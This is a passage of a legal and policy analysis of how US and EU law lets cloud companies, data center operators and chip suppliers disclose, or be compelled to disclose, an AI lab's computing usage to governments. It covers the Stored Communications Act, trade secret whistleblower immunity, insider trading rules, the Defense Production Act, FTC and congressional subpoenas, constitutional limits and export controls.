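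The oddity follows from the problem Congress was trying to solve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the constitutional protection against searches generally does not extend to information people have shared with a company, so Congress added some protection by statute. The Justice Department's manual suggests another motive, which is that companies serving the public may have no close relationship with their customers and so less incentive to guard their privacy. That description fits Amazon and Anthropic poorly, since Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic.

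A supplier might tell an independent research group, which could pass the information to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, government agencies already obtain some communications providers' location data indirectly, by buying it from brokers. But if the supplier arranged for the group to pass the information on, a court might treat that as the supplier disclosing it to the government. The group would also need enough technical detail to be credible, and the supplier's contract would probably forbid sharing it.

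The Act's limits also depend on which government receives the report. The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal or state agency in the United States, which suggests that an American cloud company could volunteer usage records to the European Commission more freely than to its own government. A cautious lawyer might still hesitate, because the Act has a separate exception for orders from foreign governments that have a special agreement with the United States. Congress would hardly have needed that exception for records if providers could already give them to any foreign government. It is also unsettled whether the Act applies to congressional requests for communications, since past bills have tried to clarify this.

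*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) describes the Act's rules as "frozen in time". The paper is criticising the rules on when a government needs a warrant, but the same complaint applies to the rules on what a provider can disclose, because Congress wrote the law for people who stored messages on someone else's computer and it now governs whether a cloud provider with a million chips can say how one company is using them.

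### Dedicated data centers and chip sellers

The Act may not cover a data center that serves only one lab. In the Justice Department's view, a service available only to people with a special relationship to the provider is not a service to the public, and its provider may disclose contents and records freely.

In the leading example, the oil technology company UOP hired Andersen Consulting for a project and gave Andersen's employees accounts on its email system. When the two companies fell out, UOP gave Andersen's emails to the *Wall Street Journal*, and Andersen sued. In *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP*, Judge Bucklo (1998) rejected the claim because Andersen's employees had received their accounts as hired contractors and UOP did not offer email to the public.

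An Anthropic Direct site resembles UOP's email system in that nobody else can use it. But UOP did not sell email, whereas the operator of a dedicated site may sell similar services to many companies. Anthropic could therefore argue that its site is just a very large order from a public provider. Under the manual, the test is whether the particular service is available to the public, so the answer could differ between two contracts with the same operator. A dedicated cluster inside an ordinary AWS data center would be harder to classify as non-public than a building that an operator designed, built and staffed for one tenant.

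A landlord that supplies land, a building and electricity does not store or process data for anyone, so it is probably outside the Act even if it would rent to any tenant. Nvidia is also outside the Act when it sells a chip, because the buyer does the processing and Nvidia provides no computing service. If a chip designer also rented out computing power over the internet, the Act would apply to its records of those rentals but not to its chip sales.

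The table applies this reasoning to the main types of supplier. Apart from the first row, the entries are inferences from the definition and from one case about email.

| Supplier | Does the Act bar it from volunteering usage records to a US agency? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler or neocloud with public accounts | Yes, unless an exception applies | It sells computing to anyone who pays |
| Company that rents whole data centers to a few labs | Unclear | It offers computing, but perhaps not to the public |
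| Operator of a dedicated site | Probably not | It runs a private service for one tenant |
| Landlord | Probably not | It provides space and power |
| Chip designer or equipment lessor | No | It provides hardware for someone else to run |

A lab could change its legal position by moving work from a hyperscaler to a dedicated site. This would split its usage data among several companies, but each might be freer than the hyperscaler to share its part with the government. SpaceX, which rents data centers to two of its rivals, is a borderline case. If it is not a public provider, its contracts and trade secret law may be the main legal barriers to its reporting those rivals, which it has a strong motive to do.

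### Trade secrets and the people who report them

Trade secret law applies to all of these suppliers, including chip designers. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. How a lab divides its chips between research and products could easily qualify, because a rival could use this to plan its own spending. The total value of Anthropic's contract with Amazon cannot qualify, because Anthropic has published it.

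A supplier can break this law by disclosing a secret it had a duty to protect. The lab could ask a court to forbid further disclosures and award damages, which the court may triple if the supplier acted wilfully and maliciously. The lab would have more trouble proving its loss if the supplier told only an agency that kept the information to itself. Federal employees can face prosecution for revealing business secrets without authority, so a confidential report should do a lab less harm than a leak to a competitor. But a confidential report may still get out, as Jassy's did.

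The 2016 law also protects whistleblowers. An individual is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation does not have to be a crime.

An engineer at a cloud company might see an AI lab it serves move most of its chips to research. If she suspects that the lab is deceiving its investors about this, she can tell a securities regulator in confidence without breaking trade secret law. She doesn't have this immunity if she only thinks the research is dangerous, because she then has no suspected violation to report. The conduct that most worries people about AI research may be lawful, so the immunity may not cover the warnings that might be most useful.

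A lab's public promises can narrow this gap. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that no existing model had crossed its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. If a supplier's employee had good evidence that a similar statement by a lab was false when the lab made it, she could report a suspected violation of securities law, even though the research itself was legal. She would need to know much more than the number of chips in use. She would have less basis for a report if the lab had promised nothing specific.

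The immunity also has limits. It protects an "individual", which American courts usually read as a human being, so a cloud company could not rely on it when making an official report. The word "solely" could exclude an executive who also hoped to slow down a competitor. The immunity covers only trade secret claims, so the engineer could still lose her job or face other legal claims. Separate whistleblower laws might protect her, depending on what she reported and to whom.

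In 2025, California passed a law that protects some employees of frontier labs who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. It covers only staff responsible for managing their own lab's safety risks, so it would not protect a technician who works for the data center company the lab rents from.

The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets is more permissive. It allows disclosures that reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if the person disclosing acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct could include behaviour that no law forbids, and the wording does not limit the exception to individuals. The EU's separate whistleblower directive also covers people who work for a company's suppliers, but only if they report breaches of certain EU laws. A cloud company in Europe could therefore make a better case for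 reporting a lab's reckless but lawful research. It would still have to persuade a court that a sudden increase in computing amounted to wrongdoing.

### What investors may do with inside information

Suppliers that own shares in a lab also have to follow securities law, and their main risk is insider trading. If Amazon learned in confidence that Anthropic's research had sped up sharply, and the news was important enough to affect the share price, Amazon could break the law by buying or selling shares before the public knew. Suppose it sold about $16.1 billion of shares, a tenth of its stake at the offering price, and then made a report that caused the shares to fall by 6%. It would have avoided a loss of almost $1 billion, and the sale would be much harder to defend than the report.

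Insider trading rules do not stop a shareholder from telling a regulator what it knows. Someone who passes on inside information is generally liable only if they breached a duty in return for a personal benefit, and the typical case involves a tip to someone who trades. An official who receives a warning is not allowed to trade on it either. Amazon could therefore report Anthropic without breaking these rules, as long as it did not trade its Anthropic shares.

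Anthropic's stock market listing has given it a new reason to insist on secrecy. A public company that gives important information to selected shareholders must normally publish it, unless those shareholders have agreed to keep it confidential. To keep sharing forecasts with Amazon and Google without publishing them, Anthropic needs to be sure that both have agreed to this. A supplier that receives more inside information as an investor is therefore more likely to have signed a confidentiality agreement covering it.

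Directors have stricter duties. FTC staff found that one person had sat on the boards of both a cloud company and its partner lab. A director in that position owes loyalty to both companies and cannot freely share one's secrets with the other or with the government. Such a director might understand the lab's plans better than anyone in the supplier's data centers but be among the least free to discuss them.

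### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced a bill on 26 June 2026 that would relax the Stored Communications Act for one type of report. It would let cloud companies tell the Department of Commerce when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The sponsors' main concern is that Chinese companies can rent advanced chips that export controls prevent them from buying.

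The *Cloud Security Act* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9546 on 30 June and referred to the Judiciary Committee the same day. It would amend the exceptions for both contents and records, so a cloud company might be able to share some of a suspicious customer's data as well as its billing records. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

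Reporting under the bill would be voluntary, a change of approach for Gottheimer, whose January draft, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would have made cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Moolenaar said in the June announcement that the new bill would "require" companies to verify their users, but its official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications", so companies apparently would not have to find out who their customers are.

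The bill would not cover a surge in computing demand at an American lab, because it concerns "specified foreign entities", a term from the tax code. The definition quoted by Tax Equity News includes companies that the US government has listed as Chinese military companies, companies on certain forced-labour lists, and entities controlled by particular foreign governments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs on such a list. Amazon could use the new exception if it suspected that a Chinese military company was renting its chips through a front company, but not if Anthropic suddenly tripled its research.

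The bill is also relevant to domestic labs. Gottheimer's office says in a press release that current law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customer records to the government, and that this creates legal risk even for a company that believes a foreign adversary is exploiting its service. If the sponsors think a company needs a new exception to report a suspected Chinese military customer, reporting a law-abiding American one must look even riskier. The press release does not settle what the law means, but a supplier's lawyers would probably read the law the same way.

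Passing the bill could even make it harder to defend a report about a domestic customer. Courts often assume that when Congress lists exceptions, it means to exclude any others. A lab that sued its cloud provider could point out that Congress had amended this section to allow more reports to the government, but only about foreign customers.

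## What a government can demand from a supplier

A supplier takes much less risk by answering a legal demand than by volunteering the same facts. Its contract will usually permit the disclosure, and a customer cannot sue a cloud company under the Stored Communications Act for handing over what a valid order or subpoena requires. But an official must first decide to use these powers, and can use several of them only if he or she already suspects a crime.

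| Power | Legal test | What it reaches | May the supplier tell the customer? | Works without a suspected crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena under the Stored Communications Act | Relevance to a lawful inquiry | Identity, types of service, session times, payment details | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | Sometimes, but it reveals little |
| Court order under the same Act | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Usage records, orders and bills | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | No |
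| Search warrant | Probable cause | Content as well as records | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | No |
| National security letter | FBI certifies relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | Name, address, length of service, communications billing | Not if the FBI requires secrecy | Rarely relevant |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | A foreign power, its agent, or a foreigner abroad as the target | Mainly communications | No | Not for an ordinary American lab |
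| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Need for the information to administer the Act | Contracts, order books, records, premises, testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission, section 6(b) | A study within the agency's remit | Written answers and business documents | Yes | Yes |
| Congressional subpoena | A valid legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | Yes | Yes |

### Powers built for crimes and spies

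Under the Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703), officials can compel a cloud company to disclose information it is not allowed to volunteer. They must show stronger grounds to get more revealing information.

A grand jury, or an agency with subpoena power, can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. The subpoena can obtain only a short list of facts, which tell investigators more about a person with an email account than about a company with a million chips. It might show that a lab has rented a certain kind of machine since 2024 and which bank account it pays from, but probably not how many chips the lab has or how heavily it uses them.

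Officials need a court order to obtain records of chip-hours, power readings and pending orders. They must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. They normally use a search warrant to obtain content, such as code or training data.

A prosecutor would have no grounds to apply for a court order if a lab had only sped up its research lawfully, but might if the lab had lied about it. Suppose a lab told investors in October that AI had not accelerated its work, and an employee then gave prosecutors messages suggesting that it had. The lab's usage records for that autumn could be evidence of fraud, and a judge could order the cloud company to produce them. A prosecutor who wasn't ready to apply could require the company to preserve the records for 90 days, and then for another 90, which would help if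 the company routinely deleted its detailed power readings.

National security powers allow more secrecy but fit the problem even less well. The FBI can send a national security letter without going to a judge, but it can obtain less with one than with an ordinary subpoena. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person". To target such a company, the government must generally persuade a special court that the company is probably acting for a foreign power. Section 702 of that law requires no individual court orders, but its targets must be foreigners outside the country. In 2024 Congress widened the range of businesses that must assist with section 702 surveillance, and the new wording could cover a data center's landlord, but Congress didn't change who can be targeted.

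These powers would suit an investigation of a foreign spy stealing a model from an American lab. Investigators might happen to learn how the lab was using its chips, but they couldn't open the investigation to find that out.

### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct private industry for the national defense. Section 705 of the Act is the broadest power in the table. It entitles the president to obtain information from "any person", require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. He can also use it to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

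Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. They don't need to suspect wrongdoing. If the supplier asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. Section 705 doesn't stop the supplier from telling the lab about the demand.

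The Biden administration applied this power to AI. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most capable models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to (Federal Register, 2024). That September it proposed requiring the reports quarterly and having them cover plans for the following six months.

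Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the proposed reporting thresholds as 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to train a model that met the model threshold.

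A cloud company would have had to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. That report would not have changed when the lab in the earlier example moved 300,000 chips from serving customers to research. Commerce might have learned more by asking further questions. According to another law firm's summary of the proposal, Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to answer them.

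President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized its proposal. This ended the instruction to collect AI reports but did not change section 705. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that Republicans had called the reporting requirements "overreach". Yet in February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The administration therefore seems to have no lasting objection to using the Act on AI companies. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

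As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from 30 September, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) shows that the government was still relying on the Act in October. A bill to extend it to 2031 passed a House committee 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

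Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It is unclear whether section 705 would survive another lapse. The section gives the president its powers for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include it in a list of provisions exempt from the expiry date. A supplier that received a demand during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for refusing it.

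People also disagree about whether the Act is a proper tool for overseeing AI. An article in Lawfare objects that using its information powers to govern frontier models conflicts with their intended "marginal role". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses motivated Biden's order. Those concerns are only distantly related to defense production. Commerce answered that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms increasingly build AI into their products, so the government has to know what models American companies can supply and how reliable those models are. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts the Act among the most promising existing powers, but accepts that a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

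Commerce would have a stronger case for studying computing capacity than for investigating whether a lab's AI was improving itself. It could reasonably ask how much AI computing the military could use at short notice and what the largest customers were using such computing for. The answers would help with both inquiries.

### A conflict between two laws

A public cloud company might still refuse to name its customers. Section 2703 lets an agency require customer records from such a company "only when" the agency uses one of the methods listed there. With its own subpoena, an agency can get only the short list of identity, session and payment facts. To get a lab's chip-hours, Commerce would need a court order, and such an order requires a criminal investigation.

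The government could reply that section 705 covers "any person" and allows demands "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and that it was asking about the supplier's own business. The own-business argument works well for a cluster's size and location, but less well for a table of one lab's monthly use. The cloud company could add that Congress passed the Stored Communications Act 36 years after the Defense Production Act and wrote it specifically for customer records. For detailed usage data, the company's argument seems better, though the outcome is uncertain.

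The Stored Communications Act probably doesn't cover landlords or companies that only sell chips, so the conflict doesn't arise for them. Commerce could ask Broadcom for its delivery schedule to Anthropic more safely than it could ask Amazon for Anthropic's monthly chip-hours. It could also ask for the lab's consent, which would remove the conflict if given. Or it could send the demand to the lab and check the reply against the other suppliers' records.

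### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, practices and relations with other companies, even if it does not suspect a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for special reports and reasoned that an agency could seek information even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The request must still be within the agency's authority, reasonably clear and relevant to its inquiry.

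The agency used these orders to study cloud partnerships. A new study could examine whether cloud companies were withholding scarce chips from labs that compete with them. Each company would have to explain how it divided its capacity, and the figures might reveal a lab's unusual demand.

The FTC is responsible for competition and consumer protection, so it would have to connect its questions to those subjects. A cloud company could also raise the same objection about customer records that it would raise against Commerce. The FTC usually sends identical questions to no more than nine companies, because asking ten or more requires approval from the White House budget office. Nine would cover the hyperscalers, the largest neoclouds and the main chip designers. The bigger drawback is that the process is slow. The companies in the partnership study had 45 days to respond, and the staff report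 appeared a year after the orders.

Congress can move faster by using a committee subpoena, which requires a valid legislative purpose and a subject within the committee's jurisdiction. Deciding whether to regulate AI research is clearly a valid purpose. The committee can demand contracts, forecasts and emails, and question executives under oath. Courts rarely block a subpoena before the recipient has to comply, and the committee doesn't have to accept a claim of commercial confidentiality. It can also publish what it receives, which makes a subpoena more dangerous for the lab than a confidential survey by Commerce.

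Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so their committee chairs will have powers the minority lacks. Many House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while Senate chairs more often need a committee vote or the agreement of the senior member of the other party. A chair could write to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first week to ask whether any AI customer had sharply changed its use of computing power.

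Enforcement would be harder under a Republican president. Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee could instead ask its chamber to sue, but a lawsuit can take years. A large cloud company would probably still cooperate to some extent, because it has other business before Congress and does not want a public fight over secrecy. It might also tell the lab immediately, and the two could prepare their answers together.

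### What the Constitution allows

Lu argues that the government can compel a supplier to disclose objective measurements, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long, much more easily than it can compel the supplier to give an opinion about what the customer was doing. Lu also finds that encrypted content is better protected than usage records. Lu draws on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

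The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A cloud company that measures its machines for its own purposes can hand over the results without creating a constitutional problem, but it may become a government agent if a law requires it to search. Lu draws this distinction from cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the images they find, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files, because no law required the scans. In another case, Facebook's brief statement that it had an "independent business purpose" was enough to show that it was not acting for the government.

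Cloud companies have business reasons to record chip-hours and power use, but they have no comparable history of inspecting training data. If a new law required them to inspect it, they could hardly claim to be doing so on their own initiative.

Automated detection causes another problem when a program flags a training run as suspicious and officials open the customer's files before any employee has checked the run. Lu reports that federal appeals courts have split on similar cases, with two holding that officials went further than the company had and two finding no violation. An alarm from a power meter might therefore justify more questions without entitling an official to read the lab's code.

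Usage records are easier to obtain because the customer has already shared them with the supplier. Encryption gives a customer a better claim to privacy, since it resembles locking papers in a box. Lu acknowledges that the legal scholar Orin Kerr rejects this comparison. In Kerr's view, the Fourth Amendment governs whether the government may obtain information, and encryption only makes information hard to understand. If Kerr is right, officials who lawfully obtained a lab's encrypted files could try to decode them without a further warrant.

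A lab could also argue that its usage records deserve more protection than Lu expects. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a week's worth of a phone's location records, even though the phone company holds them. Second-by-second power readings can show when a lab trains a model, so its lawyers might say the readings are just as revealing. The comparison is weak because the Court was worried about the government tracking people's private lives, and courts have long accepted closer supervision of companies.

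The First Amendment dispute concerns the supplier's own speech. Lu thinks a law may require routine data about computing, but that forcing a company to make subjective assessments is riskier and forcing it to write decryption software is probably unconstitutional. A 2024 appeals court decision supports part of this view, finding that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

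The opposing view is that governments routinely compel companies to speak. Courts are lenient about requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information, and for decades banks have had to report suspicions about their customers. Someone who holds this view might also treat decryption software as a tool, so that ordering a company to build it is more like ordering a lock than compelling speech. The line between measurement and opinion is also unclear. If a program finds with 98% accuracy that a cluster is training a model, its result is part measurement and part judgment.

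To detect unusual demand, the government could collect power, network and billing data and draw its own conclusions, which would avoid most of this dispute. It would then need analysts who understood the data as well as the supplier's engineers do, and even they might not be able to tell whether a lab was using the computing power for research or to serve customers.

### The European Union asks the lab

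Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission does not need to suspect a crime. It can ask for the technical documents the Act requires, which cover the computing power used to train the model, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying.

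A cloud company that only rents chips to a lab is not the model's provider, so Article 91 does not apply to it. Google must answer questions about Gemini because it develops Gemini, but the article does not let the Commission ask Google how Anthropic uses Google's chips. The Commission can ask Anthropic, but it would have no supplier records to check the answer against. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before the model is put on the market, which gives a lab an argument for withholding details about a model it uses only internally.

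Under EU competition law, the Commission can require any company, including a supplier, to provide information it needs for a competition investigation. It can also study a whole sector without accusing anyone. As with the FTC, the questions would have to concern competition, but a study of how cloud companies allocate scarce chips could produce figures relevant to an AI lab's demand for computing power.

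### Why lying costs more than refusing

A supplier that refuses to answer an official's demand often faces only a modest penalty. Willfully defying a demand under section 705 carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, although general sentencing law can raise a company's maximum fine to $200,000. A company that ignores a section 6(b) order faces a civil penalty of roughly $700 a day after a formal notice, and a court can order it to comply.

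Knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer about something important is a felony under 18 U.S.C. § 1001. A person can face up to five years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $500,000 or twice what it gained from the offense. If a lie protected $3 billion in profit from a contract, the fine could in theory reach $6 billion. The same law covers false statements in a congressional investigation. Someone who falsifies records to obstruct a federal inquiry can face 20 years in prison.

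Those fines may still be small compared with a hyperscaler's financial stake in a lab. The threat of prison matters more, because it falls on whoever signs a false answer, who may own few of the shares the lie would protect. A company that refuses to answer can also argue later that the demand was unlawful, whereas a lie would be hard to defend even if the demand was unlawful.

Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request for information without penalty, but if it answers with incorrect or misleading information, the European Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover. If the Commission issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer. Under similar rules for mergers, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for providing misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp.

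These penalties work poorly against carefully vague answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness who gives a literally true but misleading answer has not committed perjury, and that the questioner has to press for a clear one. If an official asks whether demand from AI customers has been "unusual", a supplier whose forecasts allowed for almost anything can honestly say no, and so can an executive who has avoided looking at the data. The official would do better to request figures for specific dates, which a company can't give without checking its records.

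### An official with nothing to suspect

Suppose the lab with one million chips at a single cloud company moves 300,000 of them from its products to research on 5 January 2027. An official at the Commerce Department could use section 705 if Congress has extended it, but the official has heard nothing about the change and has no reason to ask.

The lab itself might give a government reason to question its suppliers. Anthropic's admission to investors that its research had sped up a great deal would justify questioning any of them, although the admission came some time after the speed-up. Customers' complaints about slow service might also prompt a question, but a popular product causes the same complaints.

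A tip would be more precise, but someone at the lab or the cloud company would have to risk giving it. The cloud company could more safely urge Commerce to survey every large provider about changes in how AI customers use their chips, without mentioning any customer or what it had noticed. That suggestion would disclose little by itself, and the company could then answer the survey under legal compulsion. Lawyers sometimes call a demand that the recipient wants a "friendly subpoena". The company would have to want the official to know, though, and the lab's other suppliers might object to the extra work.

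A regular schedule is the most dependable trigger for a government's questions, because an agency that surveys an industry every quarter doesn't have to suspect any company in it. The Commerce Department routinely surveys industry. In November 2026 it announced, with the Pentagon, a survey of about 500 manufacturing businesses, according to Newsroom America. If the department surveyed cloud companies at the end of March and allowed 30 days for replies, the official would have an answer by 30 April, 115 days after the lab moved its chips.

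The cloud company's answer would depend on the survey questions. If the official asked how many chips each AI customer rented, the company would truthfully report one million for both quarters. If the official asked for each large customer's monthly chip utilisation and the volume of data leaving for the internet, the figures might show the chips staying busy while traffic to customers fell by as much as 43%. The company could object that the Stored Communications Act protects those figures, and the official would then have to ask the lab to consent to their release. If the lab agreed, the official could see the fall in traffic and ask what the lab was using the other 300,000 chips for. If the lab refused, the official would have no usage data, but would at least know which company to question next.

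## Duties to report without being asked

If the law made suppliers report unusual demand automatically, officials would learn of it even if they suspected nothing. American suppliers already have to disclose some things under export and securities law, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed wider duties. Two hypothetical events help compare these duties. In the "quiet shift", the lab from the earlier example moves 300,000 of its million chips from its products to research and orders nothing new. In the "rush order", it asks its cloud company for another 300,000 chips within weeks.

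### Export controls follow foreign customers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules for AI chips. Many of these rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided learning the facts.

BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, such as a buyer being reluctant to say what a product is for or ordering equipment that makes no sense for its business. A seller who notices one has to ask questions and, if the answers don't resolve the concern, hold back the shipment or contact BIS. Sellers must also keep their export records for five years.

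A supplier that avoids analysing how its American customers use what it sells may escape blame for what it never noticed, but export law does not excuse such ignorance about foreign customers. Even then, a seller that sees warning signs must usually stop the sale or apply for a licence, and it has no general duty to report its suspicion. The warning signs concern where the chips will end up and who will use them, so a rush order from a lab in California would raise a concern only if the seller suspected that the chips were bound for a forbidden user.

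BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Biden administration began to change this with a rule in January 2025. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies at risk of aiding a violation were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

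The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

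The rule also applies when a data center's use changes after the sale. For example, an operator in Malaysia that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company would need a licence to raise this to 900, even if it already had the chips. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither has its headquarters or a parent company in an embargoed country.

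The government could still learn something about an American lab from one provision. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports. If the rush order included 50,000 chips for a site in Brazil, the government could learn about them. It would learn nothing from this provision about chips that stayed in the United States, or about how the lab used the ones in Brazil.

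Other export measures from 2026 also focus on foreign parties. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies seeking certain chip licences to list remote users with ties to China or any of seven other places. The company receiving the chips must check its customers to keep out unauthorised users. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that whether they need a licence can depend on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

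### Securities law and what outsiders can infer

Publicly traded suppliers have to publish information that matters to investors, and governments can read it too. Disclosures under four sets of rules could reveal a lab's demand.

- **Large customers.** A company must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and how much, but accounting standards don't require the name. Amazon's annual revenue exceeds $700 billion, so a lab could spend $70 billion a year there before this rule applied. A separate rule requires companies to describe any important dependence on particular customers, which is more likely to affect a neocloud.
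- **Contracted revenue.** Companies publish the total revenue they expect from contracts they have signed. Amazon's cloud division had roughly $580 billion under contract in September 2026, judging by Anthropic's share of it. A new $20 billion order would increase that total by about 3.4%, and the accounts would not have to say who placed it.
- **Material contracts.** A company must file an important contract if it falls outside its ordinary business. It has to file an ordinary contract only in special cases, such as when its business substantially depends on it. Renting out chips is ordinary business for a cloud company.
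- **Redactions.** A company can black out terms in a filed contract if they are not material and it treats them as confidential. It doesn't need permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first, although the SEC can object later.

These rules leave room for judgement. SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's monthly payments in its prospectus but had not filed the contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SEC staff wrote to SpaceX on 29 May to ask whether it had considered filing it. The letter became public on 13 July, 45 days later.

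An outsider could still learn a lot from the SpaceX prospectus. It showed that Anthropic was renting capacity in two groups of data centers until May 2029. Google's later deal with SpaceX works out at about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 150,000 chips, or more if Anthropic was renting older, cheaper ones. An outsider could not estimate from the prospectus how many of the chips would run research.

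On 6 July 2026, the data center company TeraWulf disclosed in a filing that it had leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site to Anthropic for 20 years, with delivery from late 2027. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment needed two kilowatts, the site could hold about 200,000 chips. Anyone who read the filing knew about the site more than a year before Anthropic could use it. Filings can be early evidence of a lab's building plans, but they don't show what happens once the machines are running.

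The quiet shift would leave no trace in a supplier's accounts, because the lab's bill would stay the same. If the lab placed the rush order on 5 January 2027, a large cloud company would first have to include it in its January-to-March accounts, due in late April or early May. By then the lab might have been using the chips for two or three months. A smaller supplier might announce the contract sooner, because an order of that size could raise its share price.

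### The CoreWeave deal

Cape Fear Advisors also found that CoreWeave disclosed a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of its SEC filings. This finding rests on a search of CoreWeave's 2026 filings, which turned up no mention of Anthropic.

The search supports only the conclusion that CoreWeave had not named Anthropic in its filings by mid-July, when Cape Fear Advisors was writing. CoreWeave had announced the deal on 10 April, and it did not yet have to publish its accounts for April to June, the first that would cover the date of the announcement. A search for a name also misses any contract that a company mentions without naming the customer, or includes only in its total contracted revenue. The search therefore doesn't justify concluding that the money was missing from CoreWeave's accounts, or that the company was hiding a deal it had publicly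 announced.

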